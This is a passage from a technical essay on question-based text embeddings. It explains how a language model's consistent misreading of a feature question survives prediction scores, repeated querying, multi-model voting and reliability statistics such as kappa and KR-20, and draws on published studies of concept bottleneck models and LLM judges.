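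If the model had answered the math question as intended, the measurement question would have had a weight of 0. The misreading therefore gave a false weight to a question that the model answered correctly. Someone reading the weights would conclude that math papers with measurements are less likely than other math papers to be in the catalog's math section, although the collection has no math papers with measurements.

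Real question lists have many overlapping questions, so partial compensation is probably common. The dilution of mistakes that Benara and colleagues describe helps prediction, but the same overlap hurts interpretation because it lets a misread question go unnoticed.

### Wrong labels in concept bottleneck models

Research on a related kind of image classifier, the *concept bottleneck model*, provides evidence about what wrong labels do. The model first predicts named concepts, such as "yellow belly" or "black crown", from a picture of a bird, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. The concepts have the same role as feature questions. Training requires a label for every concept in every picture, and researchers increasingly get these labels from another model that handles both images and text.

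Many studies of bad labels in these systems test random errors. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each concept label with a fixed probability before training. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, flipping 20% of the labels cut the accuracy of species predictions from 74% to 50%, and flipping 40% cut it to 4%. Accuracy fell unevenly across concepts, with about 23% losing more than average. Flipping the labels of neighboring concepts together, or corrupting labels within a group such as wing color, had broadly similar results. Those errors have some structure across concepts, but unlike a misreading, they do not seem to depend on what the picture shows.

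Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, likewise flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels at random, and reported that mislabeling reduced performance by 25% in some cases. In a more realistic test, they made flips more likely where the human labeler had been less sure, but two similar pictures with the same confidence rating could still get different errors. Their training method reduced the damage, but it presumably needs such inconsistencies. If every picture of one kind has the same wrong label, the training data contain no sign of the error.

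Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) compare random and systematic label errors in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They studied systems that learn to read concepts from the internal activations of an existing image model. They argue mathematically that label errors unrelated to those activations tend to cancel out in training, while errors that follow something the image model can detect do not. For example, if a labeling model marks "boat" on every image with water, the trained system learns to report a boat when there is water.

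They tested this on computer-drawn objects with a known shape, color and texture. In one version, they flipped 25% of the correct concept labels at random. In the others, they took the labels from CLIP and DINOv3, which can score how well a picture matches a text, or from Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a description. They then trained a final classifier to identify the object from the concepts. For comparison, they also applied the correct rule for identifying objects from concepts, keeping it fixed so that it couldn't adapt to the learned concepts.

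| Source of concept labels | Accuracy of learned concepts | Accuracy of trained classifier | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, 25% flipped at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier was almost perfect every time because it could learn whatever the concept scores meant. The correct rule relied on the concept names, so it failed when the names were wrong. Grounding DINO's score of 0.04 is barely better than guessing among 36 possible objects. Its concept accuracy was still 0.85, even though Schmalwasser and colleagues observe that it had trouble detecting the concepts at all. A system that mostly answers "absent" will often be right when most concepts are absent from most pictures.

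Concepts trained on CLIP and DINOv3 labels matched those labels 79% and 85% of the time, while concepts trained on labels with random flips matched theirs 75% of the time. The systems reproduced the labels with systematic errors more closely, even though the concepts they learned from those labels were much less accurate. This supports the worry that the small predictors in question-based embeddings also learn misreadings.

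The experiment has limits. Geometric shapes on a white background are unlike the photographs the labeling models learned from, which probably made their labels unusually bad. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the errors' pattern from the effect of their number, since the labeling models may have been wrong more often than the 25% in the random version. Random errors can also do more harm than they did here, as they did to the bird classifier. They cancel out only if the training data contain enough correct examples, which is easier to achieve for simple shapes than for 112 attributes of birds in about 6,000 training photographs.

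Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, included a system closer to question-based embeddings. They asked LLaVA-Phi3, a small vision-language model, whether each concept was present in each training picture, and trained a bottleneck on its yes/no answers. They then compared the F1 of its final predictions with that of a bottleneck trained on the datasets' own concept labels.

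When the task was to detect a red pill shape in pictures of simple 3D objects, F1 was 0.54 with the model's answers and 0.99 with the correct ones, so the harm from bad labels was obvious. When the task was to predict the gender recorded in a dataset of celebrity photographs from 39 other attributes, both systems scored 0.95. Yet the concepts learned from LLaVA's answers were barely better than guessing. The study scored concepts by the chance that a picture with the concept ranks higher than one without it, which is 0.50 for guessing. Concepts learned from LLaVA's answers averaged 0.51, and those learned from the dataset's own labels averaged 0.75. Three other systems, which used CLIP or Grounding DINO, had even lower concept scores but predicted gender slightly better, with an F1 of 0.97 to 0.99.

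Some of the study's concept scores are far below 0.50, which is odd for systems that are merely bad at recognizing concepts, so the exact values deserve some caution. Debole and colleagues did not sort the labeling errors into random and systematic ones. But they found that certain learned concepts, such as "goatee" and "wearing lipstick", were heavily mixed up with others in the system trained on LLaVA's answers, which suggests its errors had some pattern.

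Some newer methods try to filter out bad labels by their uncertainty. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep a concept label only if Grounding DINO is confident enough about it. They set the threshold so that the retained concepts meet targets for matching the picture's class, covering the class's candidate concepts and not repeating one another. None of these targets involves checking a label against a person's judgment of whether the concept is present, so a confident, stable misreading could pass. Such a filter would be more likely to catch hesitant answers, which tend to vary anyway.

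All of this evidence comes from images, and mostly from models older and weaker than today's best. A bottleneck's concept scores are also usually continuous, which leaves more room for hidden information than an entry of 1 or 0. A list of 29 yes/no questions may therefore contain less hidden information than these systems do, but this may not be true of a list of 10,000.

### What a prediction score can reveal

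Schmalwasser and colleagues also replaced the named concepts with meaningless random mixtures of the image model's activations. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, the random mixtures predicted the class about as well as the same number of named concepts. With enough random mixtures, a classifier can in effect reconstruct the original activations, regardless of what each number is supposed to represent.

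A simpler argument applies to question lists of any length. If someone changes the label on an entry from "math research" to "quantitative content", the numbers in the vectors, the fitted weights and the prediction score all stay the same. Because the score does not depend on the names, it cannot be used to check which name is right. A high score is evidence only about the answers taken together, and a shortfall alone is not enough to determine whether a question is missing or misread.

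Prediction is a better test of names when the weights are fixed in advance, as with the correct rule in the experiment on drawn objects. In the math example, an analyst could decide, without fitting any weights, that a yes to the math question means the catalog should list the text as math research. This rule would be wrong for three out of four yeses. The test works only if the analyst already knows how the target should depend on the intended answers. Brain researchers rarely know this, and they fit the weights to find it out.

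Testing the fitted model on a different kind of collection can also help. The weights of +1 and −1 fit perfectly only because every quantitative text outside math reported measurements. If the new collection includes theoretical economics papers, which are full of equations but may report no measurements, the model will predict that the catalog lists them as math. Held-out texts from the original collection would not reveal this error, because they have the same mix of subjects.

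When a shortfall does appear, the texts with the largest errors may be the most useful clue. In the example, they were all math papers, although the list already had a question about math research. An analyst who notices this has good reason to read some of that question's answers before writing a new one.

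## Why asking again and voting do not remove the error

People who distrust a language model's answer often ask the same model again, reword the question or try other models, and then take the average or the majority. This helps with errors that change from one answer to the next. A misreading recurs, so the value of extra answers depends on whether it is limited to one wording, limited to one model, or shared by nearly every model.

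### Four parts of the error

Take one text, and imagine putting the question to many models in many reasonable wordings, many times each. The average of all these answers may still differ from the intended answer z. Call this difference b, the part of the error that the models share. Each model's own average departs from the overall average by a further amount u, each wording shifts that model's answers by v, and each single answer adds random noise ε. A single answer a then has the error

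a − z = b + u + v + ε.

Suppose a researcher picks M models at random from this pool, gives each one P wordings of its own, and collects S answers to each wording. The average of these answers contains M separate values of u, MP values of v and MPS values of ε. All of these are departures from an average, so they tend to cancel, and averaging n independent values divides their variance by n. But b is the same in every answer, so it does not cancel. The mean squared error of the average is

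b² + U/M + V/(MP) + R/(MPS),

where U, V and R are the variances of u, v and ε. For a whole collection, each term is an average over the texts.

As M, P and S all grow, the error approaches b². If the researcher keeps asking one model in the same words, only S grows, and the error approaches b² + U + V. The table below uses invented values of 0.10 for b², 0.06 for U, 0.04 for V and 0.02 for R. For a single yes/no answer, the mean squared error is the error rate, so with these values one answer is wrong 22% of the time.

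| Answers averaged | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One answer | 0.220 |
| One model, one wording, 20 answers | 0.201 |
| One model, 20 wordings, one answer each | 0.163 |
| 20 models, each with its own wording, one answer each | 0.106 |
| Unlimited models, wordings and answers | 0.100 |

The three middle rows each use 20 model calls. Repeating the question barely reduces the error, while changing the model removes nearly all of the error that averaging can remove.

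Researchers usually give every model the same wording. If that wording misleads all of them, its effect behaves like part of b, the shared part of the error, however many models answer. b also depends on which wordings are used. If every paraphrase contains the undefined word "protest", b includes the effect of how the models interpret that word.

### Voting on the thousand texts

In the imaginary collection of 1,000 texts, a model that answered "Does this contain quantitative content?" instead of "Is the text about math research?" got 700 right. If each answer also has a 2% chance of being flipped, the model gets on average 686 of those 700 right, plus 6 of the other 300 by luck, for an accuracy of 69.2%.

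A majority of five answers differs from the model's usual answer only if at least three of them flip, which happens in about one in 13,000 texts. The majority is therefore correct on about 70.0% of the texts, and asking more times cannot raise this figure. Voting restores the 14 correct answers that flips had made wrong, but it also reverses the 6 flips that had corrected a wrong answer by chance.

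Averaging answers does not remove the error either. If every model and wording shares this misreading, the mean squared error falls only from 0.308 for one answer to 0.292 for an average of five and 0.288 for an average of an unlimited number.

Voting across models can do better or worse than using one model picked at random, because it pushes each answer toward whatever most models say. Suppose 20% of the available models misread a question. A random model then misreads it 20% of the time, but a majority of five random models does so only 5.8% of the time. If 60% misread it, the majority of five does so 68% of the time, and a very large panel almost always will. Averaging keeps some record of the minority answer. QA-Emb, which averages two models' answers, records 0.5 when they disagree, whereas a vote among five models records only 1 or 0.

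### Errors that one model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's errors persist when it is asked again. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters on questions about science and general knowledge. Whenever a model's most likely answer was wrong, they drew 15 more answers with some randomness. They called the error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

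Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Asking again and voting would therefore fix a smaller share of the larger models' mistakes.

Tan and colleagues also tested ways of detecting errors in four models, three from these families and one from Mistral. One method samples several answers and treats differences in meaning as a warning sign. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Sampling scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This drop almost follows from the definition, since a self-consistent error leaves no disagreement to detect. A more informative result is that asking the model whether its own answer was true also worked poorly on these errors, scoring between 0.53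 and 0.75.

These were factual questions, and a model that names the wrong chemical element has probably understood the question. The study is evidence that stable errors are common and that asking again does not detect them, but it does not measure how often a model misreads a question.

### Wrong answers that models share in exams

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether different models make the same mistakes. The first dataset had 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

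Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so counting them separately would in effect have counted one opinion twice.

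Exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting, so models may choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, even if they share no flaw. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error. These possibilities weaken the figures as evidence of common flaws in the models, but a tempting wrong option can still win a vote.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested voting with 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly.

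Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, whose scores average 0.746, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that it does not help is too strong. Someone who didn't know which model was best could reasonably prefer the vote. But the vote did much worse than it would have if the models' errors were independent. If 15 models each answered 75% of questions correctly, with independent errors, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

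The hardest questions also show why models can share a wrong answer without misreading the question. Some depended on a government resolution that nobody had given the models, and others on a court ruling issued after their training data ended. One answer option gave the contradictory figure "thirty percent (10%)".

These results are also hard to carry over to feature questions because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The useful measure for these questions is whether models go wrong on the same texts. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) reports something closer to this for five models on 500 everyday calculation problems. The correlation between two models' failures across the problems was roughly 0.40 to 0.65, although the models often failed in different ways. Some of that correlation arises because some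 problems are harder than others.

### Errors that models share when judging texts

Answering feature questions depends more on judging a given text than on knowing facts. In one such task, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves and subtracted their ratings from the models'. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models' errors coincide, because a mistake in the human rating shifts both differences in the same direction.

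The closest evidence comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). A *decision model* receives a text and a list of questions with permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing anything. This is very nearly what an answering model does. The study covered TypeSafe's Jev, which made 5,003 judgments for about six cents, and Perplexity's Decider.

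Rao and Callison-Burch compared both with three inexpensive language models that reason before they answer: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All of them judged the same texts, including chatbot replies, learners' essays and chemistry answers, against identically worded criteria. Every judgment had human labels. Two of the nine collections used yes/no criteria, and the other seven mostly used three- to five-level scales.

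The researchers took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident from each of the seven collections with scales. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 errors, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. To estimate the rate expected from independent errors, the researchers measured how often each language model gave that same answer to other texts with the same criterion and human label, which was 50.3%. This baseline already accounts for general habits, such as marking everyone harshly, so the excess suggests that the models agreed on which particular texts should get that answer.

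| Language models used for comparison | Repeated Jev's confident errors | Expected | Repeated the Decider's confident errors | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexpensive models, one criterion at a time | 96.0% | 50.3% | 86.5% | 47.9% |
| Inexpensive models, all criteria together | 96.8% | 50.7% | 88.1% | 48.9% |
| Higher-priced models | 94.8% | 52.0% | 79.8% | 47.8% |

The most confident errors are an extreme sample. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models repeated its answer 19 to 34 percentage points more often than expected in six of the seven collections, and 9 points more often on learners' essays. Several people had rated the text for 72 of the 84 confident errors, and they disagreed on 62 of those, so some shared errors may be reasonable answers to questions that divide people.

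Disagreement explains much less in the yes/no collection that most resembles a set of feature questions. In that collection, physicians had judged whether chatbot replies to health questions met particular criteria. The researchers took 12 of Jev's most confident errors there, six false yeses and six false noes. The language models repeated the error in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected, even though the physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 questions. Over all 92 of Jev's errors in this collection, 56% of the verdicts repeated its answer, compared with 28% expected. The Decider's confident errors there were repeated less often, in 44% of verdicts compared with 25% expected.

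Voting did little to correct such errors. The middle verdict of the three language models matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 confident errors. This combined verdict was not significantly more accurate than the best single model in any of the nine collections, and on the essays it was 12.8 points worse. The comparison is demanding because, as with the law questions, the best model is known only afterward.

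Another remedy is to keep a cheap model's confident answers and send the uncertain ones to a language model. Jev's confidence helped identify its errors in most collections, and this procedure often saved money. But even with confidence thresholds chosen on the same data used for scoring, the procedure with inexpensive language models was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single model. When the cheap model confidently misreads a question, the procedure keeps its answer, and the language model would usually have given the same one.

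### What stronger models changed

The higher-priced models in the table (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) repeated Jev's confident errors almost as often as the inexpensive models did, though they repeated somewhat fewer of the Decider's. They were not reliably more accurate either. Over all nine collections, Terra scored 2.1 points higher than its cheaper counterpart and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 3.4 points higher than its own, mostly because of the essays, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.8 points lower than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Asking the inexpensive models to reason for longer left the share of repeated errors at 97.2%.

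This is weak evidence about the best models, because the comparison left out OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two of the three higher-priced models were older than the cheap ones they replaced. But it is evidence against assuming that a higher-priced model automatically provides an independent check.

Shared training may partly explain the overlap. The Decider's published training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label artificial examples, so the Decider may have learned some judgments from a model closely related to Luna. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data, and the makers of the language models have not disclosed theirs.

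### Conventions that the wording leaves out

Sometimes the models share an "error" because the human raters followed a rule that isn't in the criterion. In one collection, chatbot replies were supposed to use a given fact, and the criterion was that the reply "uses that fact well". For 18 replies, the data had a placeholder instead of the fact. The human raters passed all 18, apparently treating the criterion as satisfied when there was no fact to use. Jev failed 16 of them, and each of the three inexpensive language models failed 12 or 13.

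Both readings are defensible. The models' answers track the question as written, while the labels track an unwritten version with an exception for missing facts. If the author of a feature question intended that exception, then w differs from z even though the models read every word correctly. Adding more models would not help, because none of them has the missing information. (The Decider passed 16 of the 18, so the wording did not force every model to the same answer.)

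The learners' essays may involve a less obvious convention. The grammar scale runs from errors "throughout" the essay, through "many" and "some", to "few or no errors". The trained raters were scoring students in grades 8 to 12 who were still learning English, and presumably knew how many errors were normal for that group. Jev had only the written descriptions of the levels. Across grammar and five other traits, such as vocabulary, it gave exactly the same level as the raters 13.4% of the time. When Rao and Callison-Burch raised all its scores by one level, agreement rose to 50.4%, close to the 51.4% agreement between the two raters.

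A missing convention would explain this, but the Decider reached 51.0% with the same descriptions and no adjustment. Nothing in its published list of training sources explains that result. The models could also have learned a shared tendency to avoid high scores, and the researchers say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

In other cases, the human labels are doubtful. For example, two of three raters called an answer "entirely accurate" although it claimed that an SD card needs no power supply. The models marked it down for that false claim. Counting this as a model error would be a mistake if the author meant to ask about factual accuracy.

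The researchers gave all the models in this study the same criterion texts and did not try other wordings. The errors the models shared could therefore belong to b in the formula, or they could come from the wording and disappear with a different one. Either way, the result is the same for someone who sends a single version of each feature question to several models.

### What different models can still fix

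Some errors are specific to one model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B, a much larger model, consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This test is strict, because every sampled answer from both models has to match and factual questions have many possible wrong answers. The result still suggests that u can be large. If it is, asking a second model helps far more than asking the first one again.

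A second model can improve the detection of self-consistent errors. One method uses a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is wrong, then combines it with a classifier that reads another model's activations for the same answer. For Llama3.1-8B on science questions, this raised the score on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. The second model's size seemed to matter more than whether it came from a different family. Unlike a vote, this method requires labeled examples and access to the models' internals.

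Choosing models that differ from one another can also improve a vote. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much better two models' replies compress together than separately, after adjusting for the replies' length and the characters in them. Replies with a similar structure compress well together. Pairs with less similar replies shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, even after they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

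They then picked the most diverse groups of five models and compared them with equally capable groups. Under majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the comparison groups' 12.7, and 72.4 correct answers, compared with 71.6.

The benefit could differ for feature questions, since all ten benchmarks had fixed correct answers and most tested knowledge or reasoning. On such benchmarks, five models can also split among several answers without a majority, so the panel gives no answer. On a yes/no question, five models that all answer always produce a majority, so a researcher who wants the panel to abstain would need a stricter rule, such as four votes out of five. When Tieman and Markou tried that rule, their diverse groups answered fewer questions but were no more accurate on the ones they answered.

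Disagreement among models may be more useful as a warning than as a way to settle the answer. In the Colombian law study, the vote was wrong on about 48 of the 305 questions. All 15 models were wrong on only 5 of these, so at least one model disagreed with the majority on the other 43 or so. But some models were right and others wrong on 205 questions, so a lawyer who checked all of them would review two thirds of the exam. A smaller panel of models would flag fewer questions and miss more errors.

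When models disagree on a feature question, the kind of text they disagree on can be more informative than the number of disagreements. Suppose a second model reads the math question as intended, and both models flip 2% of their answers at random. They will disagree on about 316 of the 1,000 texts, and roughly nine in ten of these will be quantitative texts outside math. Someone who reads ten of them will probably notice the pattern. If the second model misreads the question the same way, the two will disagree on only about 39 texts, scattered across the collection, and reading them will show only the random flips.

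## Why reliability and quality scores pass a misread question

Nobody can read every answer to thousands of questions, so researchers usually summarize their quality in a few statistics. Most of these statistics come from psychology and education, which use them to judge tests and human raters. They usually compare the model's answers with its other answers. A question that the model consistently misreads can therefore score well on all of them, sometimes better than one it reads correctly.

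### What each statistic compares

The simplest statistic is *repeat agreement*, the share of texts that get the same answer when a researcher asks the model twice. In the 1,000-text example, the model takes "math research" to mean any quantitative content and flips 2% of its answers at random. Two runs agree on a text if neither answer flips or both do, so repeat agreement is 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.961.

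Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Two runs that each said no to a random 95% of texts would agree on about 90% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected from two unrelated sets of answers with the same shares of yes and no, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the example, 40.4% of the answers in each run are yes and 59.6% are no, so chance agreement is 0.404² + 0.596² = 0.518. Observed agreement is 0.961, which gives a kappa of (0.961 − 0.518)/(1 − 0.518) = 0.92. Most researchers would consider this very good, yet answers to the question the model answered explain only one sixth of the variance in answers to the intended question.

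*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It also works for more than two runs and for ordered scales. For two runs of yes/no answers it is nearly the same as kappa, and here both are 0.92.

The *intraclass correlation* is often used for numerical scores. Its basic form is T/(T + E), where T is the variance between texts and E is the variance between runs on the same text. This again gives 0.92. The misreading adds to T, so it counts as real variation between texts, as it does in Spearman's correction.

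*KR-20*, named after the psychometricians Kuder and Richardson, needs only one run because it compares the answers to different questions. If there are K questions, pⱼ is the share of texts with a yes to question j, and s² is the variance of the number of yeses per text, then

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²).

It is high when a text with a yes to one question tends to have a yes to the others as well.

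None of these formulas includes the intended question z. Suppose a second model reads the math question correctly and also flips 2% of its answers. The table compares the two models. KR-20 is calculated on a list with one other question, "Does the text report measurements?", which both models read correctly and answer with the same rate of flips.

| Statistic | Model that misreads the question | Model that reads it as intended |
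|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Kappa, alpha or intraclass correlation between runs | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| KR-20 with the measurement question | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Kappa between one run and reference labels | 0.27 | 0.90 |

The correct model has a lower kappa between runs because math papers are rare. It answers no for most texts, so chance agreement is 0.79 and the same number of flipped answers lowers kappa more. KR-20 is higher for the misreading because the quantitative texts outside math all report measurements, so answers to the math and measurement questions correlate when the model mistakes numbers for math. Only the comparison with reference labels ranks the models correctly. A researcher who chose between two wordings by their kappa between runs would keep the misread one.

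It therefore matters whether a published kappa compares a model's runs with each other or with labels. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) reported both kinds of agreement for language models that choose the better of two replies. Of the 16 models they re-tested, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a repeat reliability of 0.992. But its choices depended heavily on which reply came first, and its kappa with the labels was only 0.29 on problems with objectively correct answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly lower repeat reliability, 0.977, and a kappa of 0.84. Qwen is an extreme case, since only one other model combined such high reliability with a strong bias toward one position.

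Stability under small changes to the text can be just as misleading. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven models on irrelevant edits, which should not change a verdict, and on relevant edits, which should. The models that were stable under the irrelevant edits averaged 0.945 for stability but 0.319 for responding to the relevant edits.

Repeat agreement also depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. At temperature 0 the model nearly always picks the likeliest answer, so two runs agree even if it misreads the question. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), three models sorted German survey responses into categories at this setting. One, from Mistral, produced identical results in both rounds, and the other two had intraclass correlations above 0.93. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) avoids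 temperature 0 because agreement there would be trivial. Norman and colleagues recommend temperature 0 for repeat tests, which makes sense for checking whether someone else could reproduce the numbers. But perfect agreement at that setting is hardly evidence that the question was clear to the model, let alone that the model read it correctly.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade school essays repeatedly. Temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation among repeated scores, depending on the model. Every model needed only one or two runs to reach a reliability of 0.80, which Sunkavalli describes as "consistency, not correctness". On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best model's scores were further from a trained rater's than a second trained rater's were.

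The same study shows how much error a reliability figure for one model can leave out. On the Portuguese essays, random variation between runs made up 7.8% of the variance in scores, and consistent differences in how the models scored particular essays made up 14.3%. A researcher who used only one of the models would count its consistent deviations on particular essays as real differences between the essays.

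### When the same text gets the same score every time

*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) provides an unusually direct comparison of reliability with an outside measure, using responses to a European Commission consultation on regulating AI. In 348 cases, the same respondent had submitted a text and answered survey questions. The researchers ran Qwen3.5, a large open model, five times to score each text from 0 to 5 on concern about safety, concern about rights, and emphasis on transparency and explainability.

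| Score | Intraclass correlation between runs | Correlation with the survey answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.995 | 0.03 |
| Rights | 0.996 | 0.18 |
| Explainability | 0.994 | 0.10 |

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina found that the intraclass correlation between the model and the survey, rather than between runs, was below 0.15 for all three scores. The rights score was almost as closely related to the survey answer about explainability (0.16) as to the one about rights.

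The wording explains part of this. The survey asked respondents how concerned they were about safety risks. The prompt asked whether the text talked about those risks, although its scale ran from no concern or no mention to very strong concern. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina point out that nearly everyone who brings up safety in a consultation expresses concern about it. The scores therefore separated texts that mentioned safety from those that did not better than they separated mild concern from strong concern.

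A skeptic could object that the survey is the wrong standard of comparison. An organization writes a public submission for regulators, competitors and customers. It may spend pages on safety because the consultation is about safety, even if it is only moderately concerned in private. Even a perfect reader of the submission would then fail to predict the organization's survey answer.

Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, found a gap of this kind when the text and the rating came from the same form. GPT-4.1 read baseball fans' comments about a game and estimated the 0–10 rating each fan had given. With the better of two prompts, it came within one point 69% of the time. For comments that complained about practical matters such as parking or concession lines, this fell to 42–44%, often because fans had complained but still rated the day highly. Hong and colleagues,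 who work for a company with its own text-analysis platform, attribute some of the gap to the model responding too strongly to negative wording, and the rest to information missing from the comments.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina largely accept the objection. They interpret the difference between the text score and the survey as information about how organizations communicate, and treat neither measure as the truth. On a common scale, business associations showed more concern in their texts than in the survey, by 1.0 on average, while public authorities showed less, by 0.7. Purely random error would not produce this pattern. In their view, researchers should not substitute the model's scores for survey responses, but may find the scores useful for studying public communication.

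This is a reasonable conclusion, but it means that the study cannot show how often the model misread a text. Testing that would require people to read the same submissions and answer the same question. The researchers suggest that the problem isn't only in the prompt, because they tried a second one that told the model to predict the survey answers, and the correlations stayed between 0.05 and 0.16. But the new instructions also tied the safety score to how prominent safety was in the text, with the top score for texts mainly about it, so a model that followed them would again have measured emphasis.

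The study does show that near-perfect reliability could not distinguish between these explanations. The intraclass correlation would have been above 0.99 whether the scores recorded concern, emphasis or mere mention, as long as the model scored the same thing every time.

### Consistency between questions

KR-20 may look more demanding, because a high score requires the answers to different questions to correlate. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested it in a setting that closely resembles a question-based embedding. Claude Haiku 4.5 read short answers to science questions and gave a yes or no for each of ten claims on a checklist. Zhu assembled the answers from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict for every claim was known in advance.

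On 180 answers, KR-20 was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A scorer that made no mistakes would also get about 0.52, so that value doesn't show that the model scored the answers poorly.

The close match is partly a coincidence. The model was wrong in 4.7% of its verdicts, and Zhu calculated that independent errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. The model's errors clustered instead, which raised KR-20 again. If a model wrongly accepts several claims in the same answer, the answer's total rises and it looks like a better answer. If a model wrongly accepts the same claim in many answers, the claim looks more common than it is. A misread feature question likewise produces repeated errors on one question. No calculation on the verdicts alone can separate repeated errors from real differences between texts or between questions.

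In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 depended far more on the collection of answers than on the model at realistic error rates. With 4.7% of verdicts wrong, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in their number of correct claims. In the most varied collection, raising the error rate from 0% to 5% lowered KR-20 by only 0.04.

A low KR-20 may not be a fault in an embedding. A list that asks about health, politics and research is supposed to cover different properties, so the answers need not correlate. An author who dropped questions to raise KR-20 would tend to remove the ones that add the most coverage.

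Comparing the model's verdicts with the correct ones revealed a pattern that KR-20 had not. Of the 130 checklist lines, 96 had no errors, while five had 25 of the 85 errors. The model judged each line for about 14 answers, so it was wrong more than a third of the time on those five. Almost all the errors were false yeses. The model accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. One answer about refrigerators mentioned that the refrigerant expands and cools but never mentioned a valve, yet the model accepted the claim that the liquid passes through an expansion valve. It seems to have filled in a step from general knowledge, as the biomedical tagging system often did.

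This is a small study of one model, and it lost 30 of its original 210 answers to unusable model output. Zhu also copied the correct claims word for word into the answers, which probably made the task easier than most real ones. But a list of feature questions could easily have the same uneven pattern of errors. With 130 questions and an average error rate of 4.7%, an author might assume every question is wrong about 5% of the time, when a few are close to useless.

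### The score that filters questions

Question-based embedding systems also have a quality score of their own. In CQG-MBQA, Sun and colleagues use it to choose among the questions that GPT-4o-mini writes for each cluster of texts. The system draws five texts from the question's own cluster, three from neighboring clusters and two from elsewhere. GPT-4o-mini answers the question for all ten, and the score is

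quality = (yeses among the 5 texts from the cluster)/5 − (yeses among the 5 other texts)/5.

A question scores 1 if the model answers yes for every text from the cluster and no for all the others. The system keeps up to four of the highest-scoring questions from each cluster, with no minimum score. Oda and colleagues use the same formula and the same numbers of texts in their 2026 system.

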